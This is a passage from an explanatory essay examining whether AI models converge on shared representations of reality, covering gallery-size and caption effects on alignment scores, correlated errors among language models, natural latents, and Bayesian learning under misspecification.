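To separate them, the researchers needed a measure that covers the whole set but does not compare distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the shortest total length. A tree over n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. In the earlier five-item example, the vision model's tree links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car and car–truck, and the language model's links dog–cat, wolf–cat, wolf–truck and car–truck. The trees share wolf–cat and car–truck,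 two of the four links, so the score is 0.5.

On the same 204 model pairs, tree overlap survived calibration and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). The researchers conclude that agreement about relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Some of the agreement between the two measures therefore follows from how they are defined, and tree overlap is less global than its name suggests.

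They then took distances into account by giving each shared link a weight between 0 and 1. The weight fell as the link's lengths in the two models diverged, and a setting τ (unrelated to the threshold above) controlled how fast. The table gives the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% and the share of the original agreement that remained.

| τ | Weight at a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
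|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable because a stricter rule can only lower the score. More tellingly, the advantage of larger models also faded at both scales as the rule tightened. So agreement depends mainly on whether relations or distances are compared, and much less on whether the structure is local or global. The decline in the first two rows is about what we would expect if distances along shared links typically differed by 10% to 20%, which suggests that the distances disagree only moderately.

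All of this rests on 1,024 items, and the number of items turns out to matter a great deal.

### Fifteen million candidates

In a small set of pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a bus, because the set contains nothing closer. The bus can then be the nearest neighbour for both a vision model and a language model, for lack of alternatives. In a set of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbours are cars photographed in the same pose, while the language model's are captions that name the same make of car, so the two models' results no longer match, though both are reasonable.

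In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but enlarged the gallery, the set from which the models choose neighbours, first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from the web. For the vision model DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter language model, the neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Most matches that remained in the larger galleries were near-duplicate images that the researchers' filter had missed.

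Even a score of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance doesn't amount to convergence.

A larger gallery does not make every pair of models disagree. At k = 1, the score for two language models stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the gallery grew, and the score for two vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The fall appeared with other models too, and with layers chosen afresh for each gallery size. It also appeared with captions of about 500 words that an AI model had written for a million images, although the longer captions raised the scores.

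The score did hold steady when the neighbourhood grew with the gallery, so that k was always 1% of the items. With a million items, that means comparing each item's 10,000 nearest neighbours. The original test also used about 1%, with 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is coarse agreement about broad categories. Similarly, the tendency of better language models to align more closely with vision models vanished at k = 10 but reappeared at 1% of a million items.

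Enlarging the gallery doesn't change the models, only how fine the distinctions in the test are. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues' numbers, but it changes how we should interpret them. The models' neighborhoods match when we compare the nearest 1% of items, but mostly don't when we compare the nearest ten in a large collection.

### Many captions for one picture

Measured agreement is also higher when each image is paired with exactly one caption, although real images have many valid descriptions. Koepke and colleagues took a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and added the images one by one, and the score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding captions to each image lowered the score similarly, from 0.110 to 0.008.

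This fall is weak evidence about the models. Once a prompt has a dozen images, the nearest neighbours of any one image are mostly other images from the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbours in the text must be other prompts. CKA on the same representations stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of images grew. Koepke and colleagues treat the result as a flaw in the nearest-neighbour score, not as evidence of misalignment. The same flaw may account for part of the fall in the gallery experiment, since 15 million web images must include many that would fit one another's captions.

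### Overlapping worlds

Koepke and colleagues tested what images and text do share using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with captions of various lengths written by an AI model. They compared models using calibrated scores from CKA and from representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. CKA depends mainly on the few directions along which a representation varies most, while RSA weights every pair equally.

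One study used the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of that ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing description is not the only obstacle.

The researchers then rebuilt each representation from only its strongest components. With the top three, the RSA score between vision and language was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55, but lowered the score between two vision models by only 0.02. Each model's ranking of distances depends on the weaker components, so they are not noise.

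Koepke and colleagues describe this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick perceives gradients of heat and a bat perceives echoes, and their worlds overlap only in part. On this account, vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and scaling them up has shown no sign of making their representations converge.

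However, images and text evidently share some fine detail, so the claim that they share only coarse categories seems a little too strong. When the researchers compared the ordering of images within a single class, vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling, closer than they came for the full ordering. The firmer conclusion is that a substantial gap remains at every level the researchers measured, even with long captions.

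### Do newer language models still follow the trend?

Huh and colleagues predicted that alignment would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They fitted a line relating alignment to benchmark performance for the models in the original study, then used it to predict the alignment of models that beat the strongest original model on at least one benchmark.

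On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average would have (R² from −1.75 to −0.58). Alignment had levelled off. Leaving out models with further training in following instructions or reasoning did not change this. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction (R² of 0.30 and 0.49), but recent models score so highly on such tests that the scores distinguish poorly between models.

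Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* by changing the captions. They measured the alignment of 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated it with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Images and captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| WIT: short, noisy Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
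| CC3M: short, machine-written captions | 0.26 |
| DOCCI: long, detailed captions by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, captions cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |

The correlation on DOCCI remained after calibration, and it was 0.73 for a test of school science. It also remained when Herbst and colleagues shortened the captions, so they conclude that how clean and informative captions are matters more than their length. This is plausible, but the datasets also contain different images, so captions may not be the whole explanation.

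Caption quality is one reason the two studies disagree. A noisy caption limits how well any language model can match the image, and a better model can't recover what the caption leaves out. Herbst and colleagues also found a weaker trend on the Wikipedia captions.

The two groups also asked different statistical questions. Suppose five models, rising in ability by equal steps, have alignment scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The correlation between ability and alignment is strong, at about 0.88, but a line through the first three scores would predict 0.30 for the fifth model instead of 0.20. Herbst and colleagues included older families such as BLOOMZ alongside recent ones, so a positive correlation across all 21 models doesn't rule out levelling off among the newest. Settling this would require fitting a line to older models on DOCCI and testing it on newer ones.

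The studies are compatible on other points. Neither found that alignment keeps rising with skill at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Herbst and colleagues suggest this is because arithmetic has less to do with anything visible. Their results in favour of convergence also come from comparing 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, and Koepke and colleagues accept that better language models align more closely at that coarse scale. Neither group has repeated the DOCCI comparison with a gallery of millions.

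Herbst and colleagues found that with better captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with the original 0.16. That is higher than CLIP (0.29 on DOCCI), which learned from matched images and captions. Two models trained on the same kind of data scored around 0.5. Poor captions therefore explain a good part of the low original score, but a clear gap remains even with better ones.

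### World models trained on the same environment

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether predicting the same environment pushes different world models toward the same representation. They used DINO-WM, in which a fixed image encoder converts each frame to features and a six-layer predictor forecasts the next frame's features from recent features and the agent's actions.

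The researchers trained predictors on top of several encoders: four sizes of DINOv2; SigLIP, which learned from images and text; MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images; and ResNet, an older convolutional design. The five simulated environments involved navigation, pushing an object, and handling rope and granular material. The researchers chose the predictor with the best overall planning results, which was built on the smallest DINOv2, as a reference. They then measured how many neighbours each of the other predictors shared with it during training.

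Predictors built on SigLIP and MAE moved toward the reference in most environments over ten passes through the data, while those built on ResNet stayed far from it. The similarity to the reference did not simply come from the encoders. It usually dropped between the encoder's features and the predictor's early states, then often rose again with training. As it rose, the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders.

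Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet gap to architecture. But ResNet was also the weakest planner in every environment except the maze, where only some DINOv2 versions did worse. Since the platonic hypothesis predicts that weak models align less, the experiment can't show whether the gap comes from ResNet's architecture or its weakness.

They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, trained only small connecting networks, and tested whether the combined model could still plan.

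| First half | Second half | Success in the maze | Success in the wall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results suggest that the halves are largely interchangeable. On the harder wall task, the combinations that began with MAE failed almost completely, although MAE's own predictor succeeded 56% of the time. Li and colleagues summarise the results with a retention score, which divides the combined model's success rate by the product of the two original models' success rates. This score overstates how well the combinations perform. For DINOv2 followed by SigLIP on the wall task, it is 0.80 (0.62 divided by 0.90 × 0.86), but the combined model's success rate was only 72% of SigLIP's.

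The neighbour scores are uncalibrated, but this matters less here than in the studies of vision and language because the researchers averaged over layers instead of picking the best pair. A bigger concern is that frames from one trajectory resemble each other, so two predictors could share many neighbours merely by grouping those frames together, without representing the dynamics in the same way. The shuffling test would need to account for these groups, as Gröger and colleagues note for clustered data in general.

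The evidence on scale is limited. Li and colleagues varied the encoder and the length of training, but not the amount of data or the number of layers in the predictor. Planning was not consistently better with larger DINOv2 encoders than with the smallest. With training of up to 50 passes through the data, alignment rose in some cases and levelled off or fell in others.

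## Whether agreement between models is evidence about the world

Even if models converge, they could converge on something false. Two witnesses who agree are less convincing if they have read the same newspaper, and language models also have much in common. Developers train them on overlapping text from the web, mostly use the transformer design, and borrow one another's training recipes. According to the common-cause objection, models agree because of what they share, so their agreement is weak evidence about the world.

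### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they pick among the four wrong options at random, both are right 64% of the time. Both are wrong 4% of the time, and they pick the same wrong option in a quarter of those cases, or 1% of the time. They therefore agree on 65% of the questions, and the shared answer is right about 98.5% of the time (64/65). If they instead make all the same errors, they always agree, and the shared answer is right only 80% of the time.

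In the middle row of the table, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and when both are wrong they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong with the same answer | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 1% | 98.5% |
| Partly shared | 72% | 7.2% | 91% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The odds that one model's answer is correct are 4 to 1. If a second model gives the same answer, the odds rise to 64 to 1 when the models' errors are independent, and to 10 to 1 in the middle case, where they share some errors. If the models share every error, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

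### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions. They studied 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They would have done so 33% of the time by choosing randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so two students who had never met would often choose the same one.

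Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors, as the common-cause objection predicts. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If two models agree on a share c of the questions, and independent models with the same accuracies would agree on a share e, the score is

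(c − e) / (1 − e)

For the two models in the table, e is 0.65. The partly shared case, with agreement of 0.79, scores about 0.4, and fully shared errors score 1. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on two benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

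More recent models follow the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The test had only 400 pairs of responses, so each model made about 30 errors, and the correlation could plausibly be from 0.42 to 0.68.

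Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The researchers also made ten judges by giving two styles of prompt to each of five open-weight models (models with published parameters). These ten judges have a correlation of 0.21 and are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The three frontier models, with a correlation of 0.56, are equivalent to about 1.4. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.56 even a very large group is equivalent to no more than about 1.8 independent judges. These figures measure how precisely the group estimates an average error rate, not how often its majority vote is right.

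Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

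### How much of this is a shared bias

Some apparent errors may come from the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of a test's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. These questions account for about 5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but 25% of the errors of a model that scores 92%. So mistakes in the key could produce part of the trend toward shared errors in better models.

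Wrong reference answers don't seem to explain all of the error that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

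Chance also makes forecasters appear to share mistakes. Two ideal forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would have identical errors if it didn't happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, although people's forecasts probably contain more individual noise, which lowers their correlation.

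Strong models do not always make similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the errors of eight models over 62 tasks, but a correlation of only 0.12 between those of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers.

The clearest sign of a bias from training data would be several models misdescribing the same facts in the same direction. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports this for four language models asked about writing systems. All four deviated from the evidence in similar ways, attributing certain features to the scripts more or less often than it supports. The study explains this by their shared training text.

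Two models that learned the same statistical patterns from the same records should make the same mistakes, so correlated errors are evidence that models converge, but also evidence against the claim that they converge on the truth. Edamadaka and colleagues compared models of molecules and materials and found that, by one measure, the models agreed most on unfamiliar structures, where their errors were larger.

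### A common cause behind pictures and text

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that vision and language models agree because people both took the photographs and wrote the sentences the models learn from. In their account, things that occur together in human experience also occur together in what people record, so models trained on either kind of record learn the same patterns. The patterns still come from the world, but only through what people notice and choose to record.

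In the mathematical argument by Huh and colleagues, the shared representation captures pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than chance predicts. Suppose a shark appears in 0.1% of recorded scenes and a swimmer in 1%. If 0.02% of scenes show both, the pair occurs 20 times as often as chance predicts, and its PMI is log 20, or about 3. That value may reflect what newspapers choose to print, since most swimmers never meet a shark. Photographs and captions would agree on it because the same editors chose both. Even with its assumption that observation functions are one-to-one, the argument covers only the events that people recorded.

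*Reality and Practice*, also from 2026, objects more generally that the endpoint Huh and colleagues derive is a statistic about which things occur together in the data. The mathematics compares relations between items without requiring the items to correspond to ideal objects. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper proposes instead that human practice, under physical constraints, links words and images, and that categories are useful groupings of things that resemble one another without sharing an essential feature. On this view, the shared geometry is a snapshot of practices that keep changing. If so, models trained on records from different centuries should learn partly different structures, however large they grow.

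Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate: that models share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first and reject the last. Their simplest counterexample is the dragon. Dragons do not exist, but models represent the English and Portuguese words for them as close to the words for snakes and monsters, and pictures of dragons as close to pictures of snakes and monsters.

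This argument is good against the claim about fundamental reality but weaker against the claim that models learn an accurate statistical model of the world. Stories about dragons are part of the world, and a model that places dragons near snakes describes those stories correctly.

Their other example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. Learners that expect emeralds to stay green agree with one another, but the observations so far equally support expecting them to stay grue. The agreement therefore comes from an inductive bias that the learners share, and it doesn't show whether that bias is right.

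### What a shared structure is about

Agreement also leaves open what the models' representations refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a dog usually triggers a certain state in a brain or network, and a horse in poor light sometimes does too. The state could mean "dog", with the horse as a mistake, or it could mean "dog or horse in poor light", with no mistake. How often the state occurs with each animal can't settle which meaning is correct.

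For example, a network might monitor gas in a sealed, rigid tank. One of its internal values rises with the temperature, but the pressure in such a tank rises with temperature too, so the value tracks both. A second network with the same internal values would agree perfectly with the first, but their agreement would not show whether either represents temperature or pressure.

Landau and Keren favour theories on which content depends on function. If the rest of the network uses the value to open a valve before the tank bursts, the value works as a pressure gauge. They recommend studying what a network does with its representations as well as how they are arranged. They also cite, as a practical example of the puzzle, the finding by Gröger and colleagues that chance inflates similarity scores. But that is a separate problem, because the ambiguity in the tank example would remain even if the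 two networks' similarity score were perfectly corrected for chance.

### Successful theories that were false

Landau and Keren note that Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth over time. The philosopher Hilary Putnam famously argued for realism on the grounds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

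Larry Laudan challenged this view in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) by listing theories that were successful in their time but described things that, by modern standards, don't exist. These things include the crystalline spheres that carried the planets, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning materials supposedly released), caloric (a fluid that supposedly carried heat), and the ether through which light supposedly travelled. Laudan concluded that a theory's success is poor evidence that its central terms refer to anything.

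Realists reply that the list should include only mature theories that correctly predicted new kinds of phenomena, which would exclude the humours. The ether is harder to exclude, because the wave theory of light that relied on it correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. For such cases, realists argue that the successful parts of the theory survived in later theories. In 1989, John Worrall gave the example of Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory replaced the ether with electric and magnetic fields but kept the equations. Worrall concluded that science gets the structure right even when it is wrong about what has that structure. Critics answer that realists can tell only in hindsight which parts survive.

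Worrall's structural realism fits the platonic hypothesis well, since alignment scores compare only relations between items. But physicists had reason to trust Fresnel's equations because the equations held in new experiments. No comparable test has confirmed a list of neighbours that two models share on 1,024 captioned pictures. Many 19th-century physicists agreed that the ether existed, and their agreement added little to what the experiments had already shown.

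### When two learners must share a variable

The best reply to the common-cause objection doesn't rely on agreement between models. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a few summary variables carry most of the information that one part of the physical world gives about distant parts, and that very different learners will find roughly the same variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which two learners' hidden variables must correspond.

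They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorem uses three conditions:

1. Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
2. Each learner's hidden variable fully explains the connection between the two parts. Given the value of that variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.
3. X₁ alone determines Alice's hidden variable, and so does X₂ alone. They call this redundancy.

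Suppose the first two conditions hold. Then Alice can be sure that Bob's hidden variable determines hers, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if the third condition also holds. A variable that meets the second and third conditions is called a natural latent.

The temperature of a gas is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, the molecules in either of two well-separated regions are enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so redundancy holds. Once the temperature is known, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about the details of the other, so mediation holds.

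The conditions suffice because X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, so it is information they have in common. Bob's variable must account for everything they have in common, or X₁ and X₂ would still be dependent given its value. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. The third condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, and each would have to determine Alice's. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the two variables determine each other.

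The theorem also allows for small errors, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If Alice's variable satisfies redundancy up to an uncertainty of ε bits, and Bob's satisfies mediation exactly, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

To illustrate the theorem with the orbit example, suppose both learners start out thinking the two force laws equally likely. Let X₁ be sixteen releases from rest at radius 2, and X₂ another sixteen. Either set identifies the law with an error rate of about 0.3%, which leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty. Once the law is known, the two sets are independent, because only independent gauge errors remain. By the theorem, any hidden variable that explains the connection between the sets then leaves at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the law. If both sets contain only circular laps, neither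 gives any information about the law, so the full bit of uncertainty remains and the theorem guarantees nothing.

This argument does not need the learners' errors to be independent, so the common-cause objection doesn't apply to it in the usual way. It can also link a learner to the truth if the process that really generates the data replaces Bob. If one of that process's variables is a natural latent, any learner that predicts the data perfectly, and whose hidden variable explains the connection between the two parts, must contain that variable. This conclusion depends on accurate prediction and the structure of the observations, and agreement from a second model doesn't strengthen it.

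### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Wentworth and Lorell support the theorem with proofs and worked examples such as coins, dice and gases, but don't test it on trained networks. Their evidence that different networks converge includes the 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, which predates the 2026 corrections.

Real models meet the first condition only approximately, since no two trained models give exactly the same probabilities. Whether they meet the second depends on their design. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward only in its running memory. Its predictions therefore depend on the past only through that memory, and the condition holds automatically. A transformer can look back at the stored activations for every earlier word. Together these activations meet the condition, but the single vector per item that alignment studies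 usually compare may not.

Redundancy is the hardest condition to meet. In Othello with random legal moves, the current board and the player to move satisfy mediation, because once they are known, the earlier moves give no further information about the later ones. But ten moves before the end, 54 discs are on the board, and the last ten moves can come in at most about 3.6 million orders, far fewer than the number of possible boards. The later moves therefore can't determine the board, and the theorem does not guarantee that all learners share it.

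Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Height and weight are correlated, but in an idealised population where they follow a joint bell curve, no quantity can be calculated exactly both from height alone and from weight alone. Wentworth and Lorell accept that in interesting cases natural latents are usually approximate. They suggest that learners with limited capacity will often use natural latents where they exist, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

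Even where the conditions hold, the theorem ensures only that one variable determines the other. Two learners could store temperature on differently stretched scales, or mix several variables together in different ways, and still satisfy it. It therefore doesn't imply that models will place the same items close together, which is what the alignment scores measure.

In an online discussion of the theory, Adragna points out that data contain an enormous number of natural latents, and that the theory doesn't determine which ones a system will learn. A collection of dogs has the natural latent "dog", but the grey, three-legged dogs among them share further properties, and so do the members of every other subset. Two natural latents for the same pair of observations determine each other, so the ambiguity comes from how learners divide up the data. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already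 agree on that division. Two models with the same data and training recipe are likely to agree on it, so their shared training may again explain why they learn the same latents.

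## What unlimited data does to a Bayesian model's beliefs

Wentworth and Lorell compare learners that have already finished learning. To study where beliefs end up as data accumulate, we can use an idealised Bayesian learner, which starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The updated probabilities are its posterior. This learner never gets stuck in training or overlooks a hypothesis on its list, so if it misses the truth, the cause is the list, the prior or the data.

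### When the truth is on the list

Suppose a coin is fair, and the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 50% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the fair coin by 0.5/0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.4. After 50 heads and 50 tails the odds have grown by a factor of about 7.7, and after 500 of each by a factor of more than 700 million. The logarithm of the odds grows by about 0.02 per toss on average. This rate is the KL divergence of the false hypothesis from the true one, so the odds against a false hypothesis keep growing on average as long as its probabilities differ from the true ones.

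Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove that the posterior probability of the truth goes to 1 under four conditions:

1. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
2. The list of hypotheses is countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. The true hypothesis is on the list and has a prior above zero.
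4. No two hypotheses give the same probabilities to the observations.

The prior on the truth can be tiny, because a steady drift eventually overcomes any fixed disadvantage.

Hypotheses that cover a continuous range, such as every possible bias of a coin, are harder to analyse because each exact value has a prior probability of zero. With finitely many numerical parameters and some smoothness conditions, the posterior still narrows to a bell curve around the true values, with a width that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that with infinitely many parameters, the posterior can converge on a wrong answer even when the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth.

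Real-world data are rarely independent, since today's weather depends on yesterday's and an agent's actions affect what it observes next. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. For any δ between 0 and 1, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis has at least a 1 − δ chance of never falling below δ times its prior. A true hypothesis with a prior of 1% therefore has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%. The data are unlikely to rule out the true hypothesis, but the posterior may never concentrate on it.

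### When every hypothesis is false

Often the truth is not among the hypotheses the learner considers, which statisticians call misspecification. Robert Berk studied this case in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theory to very large classes of hypotheses in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). They prove that, under conditions on the prior and on the size of the class, the posterior concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, so the learner becomes certain of the closest wrong answer.

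Suppose that Y is always X², apart from a trace of measurement noise, and that X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner considers only straight lines, Y = a + bX, with bell-curve noise of unknown size. Among these hypotheses, the one closest to the truth is the line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of X and X² divided by the variance of X:

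b = (1/4 − 1/6) / (1/12) = 1

The average of X² is 1/3 and the average of X is 1/2, so the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

This line accounts for 94% of the variance in Y, and its typical error is about 0.07. The learner's posterior standard deviation for the slope falls from about 0.026 after 100 observations to about 0.0003 after a million. The learner therefore becomes certain that the slope is 1, although the true slope rises from 0 at X = 0 to 2 at X = 1. At X = 3 the line predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9, which is more than 80 standard deviations away by the learner's estimate of the noise.

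The learner's uncertainty about the best line is also wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior still approaches a bell curve but its ranges for a parameter are not valid confidence ranges. In the parabola example, a 95% range for the slope contains the best value, 1, in only about 88% of large samples.

Two false hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads and gives both the same prior. Every head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and every tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 for one of the two hypotheses. As the tosses continue, the learner swings between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly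 certain of the other. Its forecast for the first toss was a 50% chance of heads, which is correct. After 100 tosses its forecast is close to 25% or 75%, so the data have made its predictions worse.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a more troubling failure in ordinary regression. Their models all assumed that the noise had the same size everywhere, but in their data it varied from point to point. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more dimensions instead of settling on a good simple one. They also showed that the standard theorems about misspecified learners do not cover this regression model.

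Their remedy is to raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power, which they call the learning rate. With a power of 0.5, a hundred observations count as fifty, so the model's beliefs concentrate more slowly. Their method, SafeBayes, sets the power from the data. It gave encouraging results on the examples where the standard method failed, although the true hypothesis is still missing from the list of candidates.

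Exact posteriors usually take too much computation, so researchers often use variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that this approximation centres on the same closest wrong value as the exact posterior.

### When two hypotheses fit equally well

If two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, as the two force laws were on the circular orbit, Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number after every observation. So their ratio stays at its prior value no matter how much data arrives.

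Two hypotheses could explain why two warning lights in a factory, each on half the time, match 82% of the time. One is a direct cause, in which the first light's circuit drives the second light, which copies the first 82% of the time. The other is a hidden common cause, in which an unseen sensor drives both lights and each independently copies it 90% of the time. The lights then match when both copy correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both fail (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), for a total of 82%. Under either hypothesis, both lights are on 41% of the time, both are off 41% of the time, and each kind of mismatch occurs 9% of the time.

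Suppose the learner starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the direct cause. After a million readings, the odds are still 3 to 1. But the hypotheses make different predictions about an intervention. If an engineer switches the first light on by hand, the second light should be on 82% of the time under the direct cause and 50% of the time under the hidden cause. The learner forecasts the weighted average, 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 50% = 74%, which is wrong under both hypotheses.

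With only passive readings, the prior permanently determines how the learner divides its belief between the hypotheses. A common choice of prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the hidden sensor takes ten extra bits, the odds against it start at 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Even if the sensor is real, the learner will give it a probability of about 0.1%, however many passive readings it collects. An experiment could change this. If the engineer switches the first light on 40 times and the second comes on in 20 of them, the odds shift by a factor of about 38,000, to about 37 to 1 in favor of the hidden sensor.

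### Why predictions can converge while beliefs about causes do not

Two classic theorems guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions improve, and people sometimes take them as guarantees that it finds the truth.

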